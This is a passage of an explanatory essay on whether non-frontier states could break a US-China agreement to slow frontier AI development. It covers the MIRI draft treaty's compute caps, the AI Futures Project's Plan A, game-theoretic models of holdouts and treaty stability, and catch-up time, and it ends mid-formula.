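# Could non-frontier states break a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development?

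## What would a slowdown agreement restrict, and who could stay outside it?

A slowdown agreement is a deal between states, led by the United States and China, to pause, cap or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The two countries would have to lead because most work at the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability reached so far, happens inside their borders. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Researchers and AI company staff have proposed several versions, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems they cannot control before anyone knows how to make them safe.

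Non-frontier states also have AI chips and good engineers, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A holdout is a state that stays outside the agreement, or leaves it, and continues the restricted work. How much harm a holdout could do depends first on what the agreement restricts, and proposals differ widely on that.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model consists mainly of hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set them in two stages. In pre-training, a program works through an enormous collection of text, code and images, repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model predicts the material well. In post-training, developers train the model further to add or improve abilities, for example by rewarding it when it fixes software. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks,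 without changing its weights.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. One H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Analysts express stocks of other chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. With methods held constant, more training compute generally yields a more capable model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit capability itself, but an inspector can check compute before training, when nobody can yet predict with confidence what the model will be able to do.

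Chips are also the input that leaves the most physical traces. Data and methods can be emailed across borders. Researchers are few enough to count, and Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. But knowing where a researcher lives does not tell a government what she is working on. Chips cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025, and frontier training takes thousands of them and a lot of power. They also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, a caveat Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

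### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose staff believe that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, is the most detailed anyone has published. It has fifteen articles and centers on four numbers.

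| Activity | Line | Rule for members |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| New training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Connected group of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a monitored site |

The cap on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by the middle of that year. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about thirty had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. A member could keep running all of these models, but the next one it trained would have to use less compute than many existing models did. Scher and colleagues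 deliberately set the cap this low as a buffer against methods that get more out of each operation.

The separate cap on post-training covers existing models. Many of these have open weights, which means their developers have published the model files and anyone can download, run and alter them. Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty can stop people from using those files, but they think one can stop large modifications. They therefore set the limit for further training at a tenth of the limit for new models.

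A developer in the middle band must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and consent in writing. So a French university lab that wanted to train a model at a tenth of the cap would need permission from both the United States and China.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab might own. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory, move it into a declared site and register it. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored. The rationale is that even sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the training cap.

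A limit on hardware alone would become less effective over time, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish work on these topics that the coalition (the states that have joined) prohibits. Applied work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or industrial automation stays legal.

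For a non-member, the export rules matter most. Coalition members would refuse by default to sell it AI chips or the equipment for making them. They would also need authorisation to sell it any other chip made at the 28-nanometre level or finer. That standard is more than a decade old, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Under the draft's first article, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A non-member could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could block this too. If these restrictions failed, the draft would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

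The makeup of the governing council affects who would join. Authority rests with an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text with the same compute limits, instead gives the council fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and most decisions take a majority. France, Britain and Russia would have seats on that larger council, and India could be elected to one. Under the two-member council, all four would at first be asked to follow decisions they had no vote on.

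The proposed agreement also restricts inference only lightly. Scher and colleagues reasoned that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That premise now looks weaker. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said that Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase (Quartz, 2026). Once models can do much of the work of AI research, a holdout with a strong existing model and enough chips to run it can make progress without a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues wrote that an agreement would then have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive inspection.

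### Two looser designs

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. They let AI improve under a shared limit that rises over time, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume development towards superintelligence in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario.

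Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to sites that both can audit. The project's forecasters estimate that this would catch 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret programme running on the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a runaway advance. Those figures come from modelling, and no one has tried such a search. They also explain the schedule, because the planners want to finish before hidden projects mature and before the deal itself weakens.

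Plan A differs from the MIRI draft in three ways that matter to a holdout state. It allows data centre construction to continue, partly in third countries. The scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each power could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed. Plan A also makes AI research public, whereas the MIRI draft would suppress the most sensitive research. Finally, it offers other governments data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but does not need their consent, since "no other country really has the ability to do much with AI", as Astral Codex Ten puts it.

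Scher and colleagues believe nearly the opposite, that a deal between the two powers without global enforcement would be broken by the next closest actor, "likely in a couple of years". The two fullest plans for a slowdown therefore disagree on whether outsiders matter, and neither argues the point at length. Scher and colleagues base their estimate on a comparison of countries' models in 2025, and add that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten dismisses outsiders in an aside, while describing a scenario that assumes wise American leadership.

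The loosest version is called "pacing". On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The copy Willison described on his weblog had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

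In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slowing improvement in the models themselves so that work on the risks could keep up. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out that only the first of the plan's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, is a commitment. The other two are requests for everyone else to act. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved on to principles for legislation.

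None of this yet sets a limit that a state could exceed. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists what the industry would have to settle first, starting with whether "paced" refers to what models can do or to how companies divide their computing power. The interview also describes verification as a young science.

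### Where diplomacy stands

In the first official reactions to Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and President Trump indicated that he was not interested in government-backed pacing, Leicht and Singer reported in mid-September. They expected China to soften its position if Chinese companies began to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Contact between the two governments has grown since then. Late that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, and the White House announced that both would use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish basic safeguards. The American treasury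 secretary told reporters afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

At the same gathering, Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the big unresolved disputes. The two governments now have a place to discuss a slowdown, but they have not agreed to one, and nothing they have announced limits anyone's training compute.

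### Which states could stay outside

Nearly two hundred states would have to decide whether to join, and what each could do from outside depends on what it holds.

A few non-frontier countries supply the chip industry. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory, and Japan supplies materials and machine tools. Any agreement's export controls would run through these places, so the coalition needs them more than almost any others. But none of them has the whole supply chain, since ASML's machines can't make chips without a factory and memory is useless without processors. Taiwan's participation also raises a legal problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which Taiwan observes the treaty and accepts inspections without being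 a party.

The Gulf monarchies, especially the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have money, energy and growing numbers of imported AI chips, but fewer researchers of their own. If they stayed outside an agreement, their position would weaken over time, because AI chips are typically used for only a few years and the coalition would refuse to supply replacements.

France, Britain, Canada, India and Israel have strong AI researchers. A large share of the world's most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and several of these five states have companies that train their own models some distance behind the frontier. Their stocks of chips are small compared with America's. Russia only partly fits this group. It has capable scientists but few modern chips, and its nuclear arsenal makes the harsher kinds of enforcement hard to imagine.

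All the other states have little of each of these things. They can offer territory and electricity for someone else's data centre, or a jurisdiction where restricted research is legal.

The categories overlap. South Korea, for example, has a key supplier and is also a mid-sized state, meaning one with money, engineers and some AI chips but no frontier developer. France, the UAE and India are also mid-sized states. Such states could pool their resources, with one providing chips and another researchers. A state's status can also change. The MIRI draft lets a member withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the coalition would try to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

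### Three ways to defeat an agreement

The most direct route is breakout, in which a holdout builds an AI system that the agreement was meant to prevent. A holdout can break the rules without breaking out. Training its own copy of DeepSeek-V3, for example, would exceed the MIRI cap threefold but only reproduce a model that already exists. To break out, it would have to exceed the level at which the coalition was holding AI capabilities, and that level depends on the agreement's design. Under the MIRI draft, the level stays roughly constant. Under Plan A, it rises until 2035, and members meanwhile have far more capable AIs than the holdout does. Either way, the holdout needs chips, skilled people and enough time before others intervene.

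Erosion happens when a holdout's research, chips, hosting or published models make forbidden development cheaper for everyone. No single state has to reach the frontier for this to happen. A laboratory in a non-member country might publish a method that halves the cost of training, or a government might rent out a data centre without monitoring what its tenants do there. Readers disagreed about how far this could go in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. One predicted that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which rules about data centres would have little effect. Another answered that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so small outside groups would make little progress. If the second reader is right, a coalition that controls the chips also controls most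 of the research.

An agreement unravels when members leave because they fear a holdout or no longer trust one another. The holdout's project doesn't have to succeed, or even exist, if Washington or Beijing believes the threat is real. Scher and colleagues write that leaders would weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Members might also fall out over something unrelated to AI. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

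## When can one state outside an agreement make it fail?

How much damage one outsider can do depends on how the restraint of separate states combines. Economists study this kind of question in their work on public goods, which are benefits that reach people whether or not they contributed to them. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of a slowdown believe, restraint is a public good, because it would also protect states that gave up nothing.

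*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining contributions. Under summation, only the total matters, so adding or losing one small contributor changes little. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, just as a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest single contribution counts, as when several laboratories search for the same vaccine. The economist Scott Barrett has applied the distinction to relations between states. Cutting carbon emissions depends on total effort, so the climate would hardly change if Monaco refused to take part. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, since one country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others.

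Which rule fits AI depends on the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. If the harm grows with the amount of advanced AI in use, as it might with fraud, cyberattacks or lost jobs, restraint works like cutting emissions. The United States and China would contribute most of the restraint, and a small state that stayed out would reduce the total only slightly. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, success depends on the weakest link, and a single state outside the agreement could make it fail. The MIRI Technical Governance Team takes this view in a defence of its draft treaty: "It only takes one uncautious non-party AI project" to cancel the sacrifices of all the members.

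Even then, most states could not make the agreement fail on their own, because a country without chips or engineers can't build superintelligence, whatever its government wants. A holdout's position relative to the frontier matters too. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the chance of disaster depends on how far the most capable developer has moved ahead of safety research, so a holdout adds to the danger only when it passes the level at which the coalition stopped.

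Hirshleifer showed that weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding, in which people enjoy a benefit that others provide, even though such goods sound harder to supply. Suppose each state gives up 3.5 units of benefit by showing restraint and gains 10, but only if every state takes part. Universal restraint then leaves each state 6.5 units better off, and if one state quits, every state loses the 10, including the one that quit. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments fitted the theory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

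This result requires every state to value the good above its cost. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated might value the good at 2, less than the cost of 3.5, and stay out. The others would then bear their costs without getting the good, and would have reason to stop.

Nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous, which weakens the incentive to hold back. Barrett's research on climate catastrophe, summarised in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), found that when states cannot locate the threshold, they may pledge less than their collective target requires and then deliver less than they pledged. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that all of them want to avoid. An AI developer in a similar position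 could always argue that one more training run will not cross the threshold.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small

In the best-known treaty models, the outcome depends on the total effort of all states. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models identical states, each free to join a treaty or not. Members decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone.

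Suppose a state that restrains its AI development loses 3.5 units and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. No state will do this alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If three states did it together, each would gain 3, which is still less than it loses. If four did, each would gain 4 and come out 0.5 ahead.

A coalition of four is also the largest that holds. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing to restrain themselves, so they give up and the leaver loses its 0.5. In a coalition of five, each member is 1.5 ahead, but a member that leaves gets 4, because the other four will carry on without it. It therefore gains 2.5 by leaving. A member of a coalition of fifty or two hundred would gain the same amount by leaving. In a world of two hundred states, each would be 196.5 better off if all of them restrained themselves. Instead, four states restrain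 themselves and gain 0.5 each, while the other 196 gain 4 each by doing nothing.

Barrett's general rule is that the size of a stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Large coalitions therefore hold together only when their members gain little. In a world of 150 states, if each state's restraint cost it 149 and still gave every state 1, all 150 would stay in, but each would gain only 1. Other assumptions about costs do not help much. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* describes the basic model of environmental treaties, in which no more than three states sign.

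These results hold even if every member keeps its promises, and the coalition in the example still stops at four. Barrett allowed that members might do so, since international law has a strong norm that states comply with treaties they have signed, but no comparable norm obliges them to sign.

If states outside the agreement face a penalty of more than 2.5, a state no longer gains by leaving, and full membership is stable. The 1987 ozone treaty imposed a penalty of this kind by restricting trade with non-members.

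But a penalty's effect may depend on how many states impose it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied tariffs that each member places on each outsider. If one member's tariff cost an outsider 0.05, each state would prefer to stay out until more than fifty others had joined, and would then prefer to join. One solution is to write this tipping point into the treaty, so that the penalties start only when enough states have ratified. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a rule in laboratory games. Groups that had it were less likely to try the linked agreement, but more likely to succeed when they did.

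Proposals for climate tariffs often assume that outsiders will not retaliate. When Barrett and Dannenberg allowed retaliation, penalties more often had no useful effect. Retaliation would be less of a problem for an AI coalition, because its main penalty would be withholding chips, and few outsiders could respond in the same way. The exceptions are countries like the Netherlands and South Korea, which could withhold chipmaking machines or memory chips that the coalition needs.

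Barrett also treats states as identical, whereas the United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI work. On the total-effort view, this concentration helps, because a treaty between those two could supply most of the restraint. It helps little on the weakest-link view, because a stable treaty among the four most capable states would still fail if a fifth could build superintelligence and chose to. Penalties or some other barrier would therefore have to reach every state with that ability.

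### Several holdouts over several years

A coalition that faces more than one such state needs to know how the risks combine. Let p be the chance that one holdout achieves breakout in a given year. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If there are n holdouts, the agreement lasts T years and every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of them breaks out is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ

If each of ten holdouts has a 1 percent chance of breakout per year, the chance that at least one breaks out within five years is about 40 percent. With three holdouts it is 14 percent, and with one it is 5 percent. Persuading nine of the ten to join therefore reduces the risk about as much as making breakout ten times less likely for all of them. The 1 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this probability for any country.

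The assumption of independence is doubtful because holdouts would read the same research and face the same chip shortage. If all ten succeeded or failed together, they would be no more dangerous than one, and the exposure would be 5 percent. If they were less strongly correlated, with p equally likely to be zero or 2 percent for all of them, the exposure would be 32 percent. So for a given average p, correlation lowers the chance that any holdout succeeds. Contact between holdouts raises that chance, because one that publishes its methods or sells its spare chips increases p for the others.

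A constant p is even harder to defend. A state that starts far behind has almost no chance in the first year, and its chance grows as methods improve. Suppose p begins at 0.1 percent for each of ten holdouts and doubles every year. The combined risk over the first five years is 27 percent, and the risk in the sixth year alone is 28 percent. Worn-out chips and tighter enforcement could instead lower p over time. The actual trend depends on how quickly a follower can catch up, but an average from an agreement's early years could be badly misleading about later ones.

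### When a holdout would go ahead

The size of p also depends on what governments choose to do. A government outside the agreement could compare the expected value of an attempt with the benefit of membership. It goes ahead if

(1 − d)(sW − rL) − dP − C > B

The example values below are in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that other states stop the project | 30% |
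| s | Chance of success if nobody stops it | 20% |
| W | Gain from success | 100 |
| r | Chance of catastrophe if nobody stops it | 1% |
| L | The state's own loss in a catastrophe | 300 |
| P | Penalty if others stop the project | 10 |
| C | Cost of the project | 3 |
| B | Benefit of membership | 5 |

If nobody interferes, the project is worth 17, which is 20 for the chance of success minus 3 for the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying 17 by the 70 percent chance of escaping interference gives 11.9. Subtracting 3 for the expected penalty and 3 for the project's cost leaves 5.9. Membership is worth only 5, so the government goes ahead with the project.

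If the coalition raises its chance of stopping the project from 30 to 40 percent, the value of the attempt drops to 3.2 and the government stays out of the race. Detection and interference reduce the expected gain and also raise the expected penalty. A severe penalty has little effect if the coalition will probably never get to impose it. The coalition can also offer better terms of membership, such as the use of supervised computing clusters, which the MIRI team proposes. In this example, an increase in B from 5 to 6 would be enough.

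The loss L includes only what the state itself would lose. A country with one percent of the world's people would suffer roughly one percent of the deaths in a global catastrophe, and the rule doesn't require its government to count the rest. An attempt can therefore be rational for the holdout even when it would be terrible for the world. A government that expects to lose a war, or to lose power at home, might also put very little value on a future inside the agreement. This calculation doesn't show what mid-sized states actually want.

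### States that disagree about the danger

The most contested number in the rule is r. If the same government put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the attempt would be worth −2.5 and the government would not consider it. In the example, the attempt is worthwhile only if r is below about 1.4 percent. Experts disagree about whether the real risk is above or below such a threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives survey figures showing that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster as severe as permanently losing control. The rest think it less likely, and a government that wanted reassurance could find a respected scientist to provide it.

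When any one of several states can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each member of a group acts on its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, even when all of them want what is best for the world. Suppose that building superintelligence is too dangerous, and that each capable state independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance of a mistaken attempt is 10 percent with one such state, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. None of these governments needs to be reckless or selfish. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner has often paid too much because the item goes to the bidder who values it most highly.

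Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an agent gives weight to the fact that others in its position have held back. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support this principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a fair reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but it is less persuasive for superintelligence, because people can look back only on the mistakes they survived.

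The unilateralist's curse also applies to enforcement. If several coalition members could each bomb a suspicious data centre on its own authority, the member with the most alarming intelligence report would act, and that report might be wrong. Requiring joint decisions reduces this risk but slows action against a real breakout.

### When a great power would leave

A holdout can also make the agreement fail without building anything. The MIRI team describes several ways this might happen. Monitoring outsiders costs money, and the burden is greatest for small economies that are still deciding whether to join. Companies in non-member states can undercut companies that obey the rules, and the undercut companies then lobby their own governments to stay out or leave. Members could also move forbidden research to a non-member's territory. This would be especially harmful between the United States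 and China, since each would have to ask whether an unexplained laboratory in a third country belonged to the other.

How much suspicion the two powers can tolerate depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too, and races only if it expects the other to race. Changing the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or rewards, but in a trust dilemma good information about the other side may be enough.

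In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a game in which two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. Both accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. Cooperation becomes more stable as the perceived risk rises. But Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build human-level AI, so their basic game leaves out the option of stopping.

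*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face a trust dilemma. A race to superintelligence could end in war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy at home, and a state concerned with survival would rather avoid all of these. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side also holds back exceeds one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

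The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion in its analysis of when a state would build superintelligence if its rival had paused. That choice depends only on the probability of doom and on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent probability is enough to make pausing attractive. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the probability has to reach 50 percent. How much a state fears losing the race does not affect the threshold, because in this game a state whose rival has paused cannot lose.

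All three models have two players. Katzke and Futerman deliberately limit the number of players, arguing that only well-resourced states could build superintelligence, but they concede in a footnote that better algorithms or distributed training could change this.

Adding players to the game makes it much harder for a government to trust that everyone will hold back. Suppose ten other states could build superintelligence, and restraint is worthwhile only if all of them hold back. If a government is 80 percent confident in each state and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 10.7 percent. That is just below the one-in-nine chance the government needs to justify holding back itself. With only one other state, 80 percent confidence would easily be enough to sustain the agreement.

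Adding a holdout also changes the essay's result, because a state that pauses can now lose. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and any attempt to build carries a 15 percent chance of doom. With two players, building alone is worth −0.5 on average and pausing is worth 0, so both pause. If a holdout breaks out, however, each pausing power's expected payoff is −2.2. A great power that could quit the agreement, build first and meet no opposition would do so once the chance of a breakout passed 23 percent. But its rival is unlikely to stand aside. If quitting starts a race that each great power is equally likely to win, quitting is worth −1.35 on average, and it is better than pausing only if the chance of a breakout is above 61 percent.

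The exposure from three holdouts, calculated earlier as 14 percent, is below both thresholds and would not justify leaving. The 40 percent exposure from ten holdouts would justify leaving only for a power that expected to race alone. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but the gap between the 23 and 61 percent thresholds has a more general cause. Each great power's fear of the other gives it a reason to tolerate some danger from third parties.

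To be worthwhile, leaving the agreement also has to protect a great power from the holdout. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence can stop all later ones. If it can't, a great power that leaves and builds superintelligence first still faces the threat from the holdout, and has added the risk from its own system. Governments could also act against the holdout directly. The MIRI team expects them to try sabotage first, and to abandon the agreement if they have their own chips and doubt that the sabotage will work.

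### How unequal players change the result

Mid-sized states differ from great powers both in what they could build and in what they would gain from an agreement. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips with built-in means of verification, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give a condition for two equal powers to stay in a deal. A power stays if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding doom and by its chance of winning after it defects, is less than the value of the deal, which they set at 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of doom is 10 percent, a power would need a 74 percent chance of winning for defecting to be worthwhile. Fast detection should keep its chance much nearer to 50 percent.

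A mid-sized state would probably not value the deal as highly. If it had a small share of the world's wealth and power under the agreement, winning might be worth ten times as much to it as the status quo. Under the same formula, it would defect for an 11 percent chance of winning. A deal that satisfies two equal powers could therefore still leave a weaker state tempted to defect, although that state might never have even an 11 percent chance.

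Roussel and colleagues again model only two states, a leader and a laggard. Each can pause, which is slow and safe, or race, which is faster but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for the world. In one region of their results, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. One of their cases is a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what building it requires, so even a modest lead in capability matters a lot. If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, their formulas imply that in this case the leader keeps pausing while the laggard races, as long as the laggard would have less than about a 15 percent chance of winning on equal terms. Above that, the leader races too.

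In that case, the laggard has little incentive to race. A laggard with a 1 percent chance of winning on equal terms can raise that to about 4 percent by racing, and after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, it gains about 1.4 percent of the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues leave out project costs, penalties and the chance that anyone intervenes. Even a modest penalty of the kind in the decision rule above would outweigh this gain. However, based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, they expect that adding states would narrow the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

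Fudenberg and Koh also model two players, in this case companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time, and a disaster ends the profits of both. When the risk of disaster is low they race, when it is high they can sustain a slower pace, and in between either outcome is possible. In the slower equilibrium, the company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, while the leader waits for safety research to advance. So a holdout that is catching up does not by itself force the leader to resume. The slowdown is at risk if the holdout draws level and refuses to slow down, or if it can hide its progress. In their model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see each other's new capabilities.

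A shared threat from outsiders might lead the great powers to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of competition to include risks that build up over time, such as the spread of dangerous AI to more actors. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. For that to happen, both powers would have to see the holdout as a common problem rather than a useful ally.

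A great power can stay in the agreement, watch the holdout and leave later, provided that it could restart its own programme and finish before the holdout. A large stock of idle chips therefore reassures its owner but worries the other great power. Aarne and Petrie warn that under an agreement that relies on verification alone, members keep large amounts of computing power that they could immediately turn back to forbidden work, so a first defection could set off a very fast race.

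## How fast could a follower catch a leader that has stopped?

A great power that keeps to an agreement while watching a holdout needs to know how long it can safely wait. That depends on catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Catch-up time can be much longer than the follower's current lag, because a country six months behind has been learning from the leader and will have less and less left to learn from it once the leader stops.

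Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this effect. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods and abilities from the leading developers to those behind them. With Gan's values filled in, the equation for the follower is

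monthly progress = a × 2^(t/12) × 10^B + D × (F − B)

F is the leader's capability, B is the follower's, and t is the number of months since the start. The first term is the follower's own research, which has a base speed, a, of 0.0016 a month. Research speed doubles every year as compute grows, and it rises tenfold between 0 and 1 on the capability scale because better AI speeds up research. The second term is diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month (D = 0.106) and stops when the follower catches up.

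In the main scenario, the leader is at 0 and the follower is at −0.058, six months behind. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind and has as much compute as the leader, but learns nothing from it, needs only 4.4 months.

These numbers are a scenario's inputs and results, not measurements. The lag and the 12 months both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which put America's lead over China at about 4 to 8 months in August 2026 and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked out how much diffusion would make both figures true at once. The answer is sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of progress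 if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The scale also starts at a milestone that the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's staff placed between 2027 and 2030.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), provides a rough check by comparing models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In July 2026 the best Chinese model was about five months behind. But if the Chinese trend continued, no Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, 11 months later. That fits Gan's ratio of two to one, but it is weak support, because Mythos was an unusually large jump and the trend reflects years in which American companies kept giving Chinese companies something new to learn from.

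### A follower with fewer resources

Gan's follower resembles China much more than it resembles France or the UAE. A simplification of the model, which Gan does not apply to mid-sized states, gives some idea of how a weaker country would fare. Suppose the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, with no growth in compute and no extra help from better AI. A gap of G then shrinks by a + DG each month, and the catch-up time is

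(1/D) × ln(1 + DG/a)

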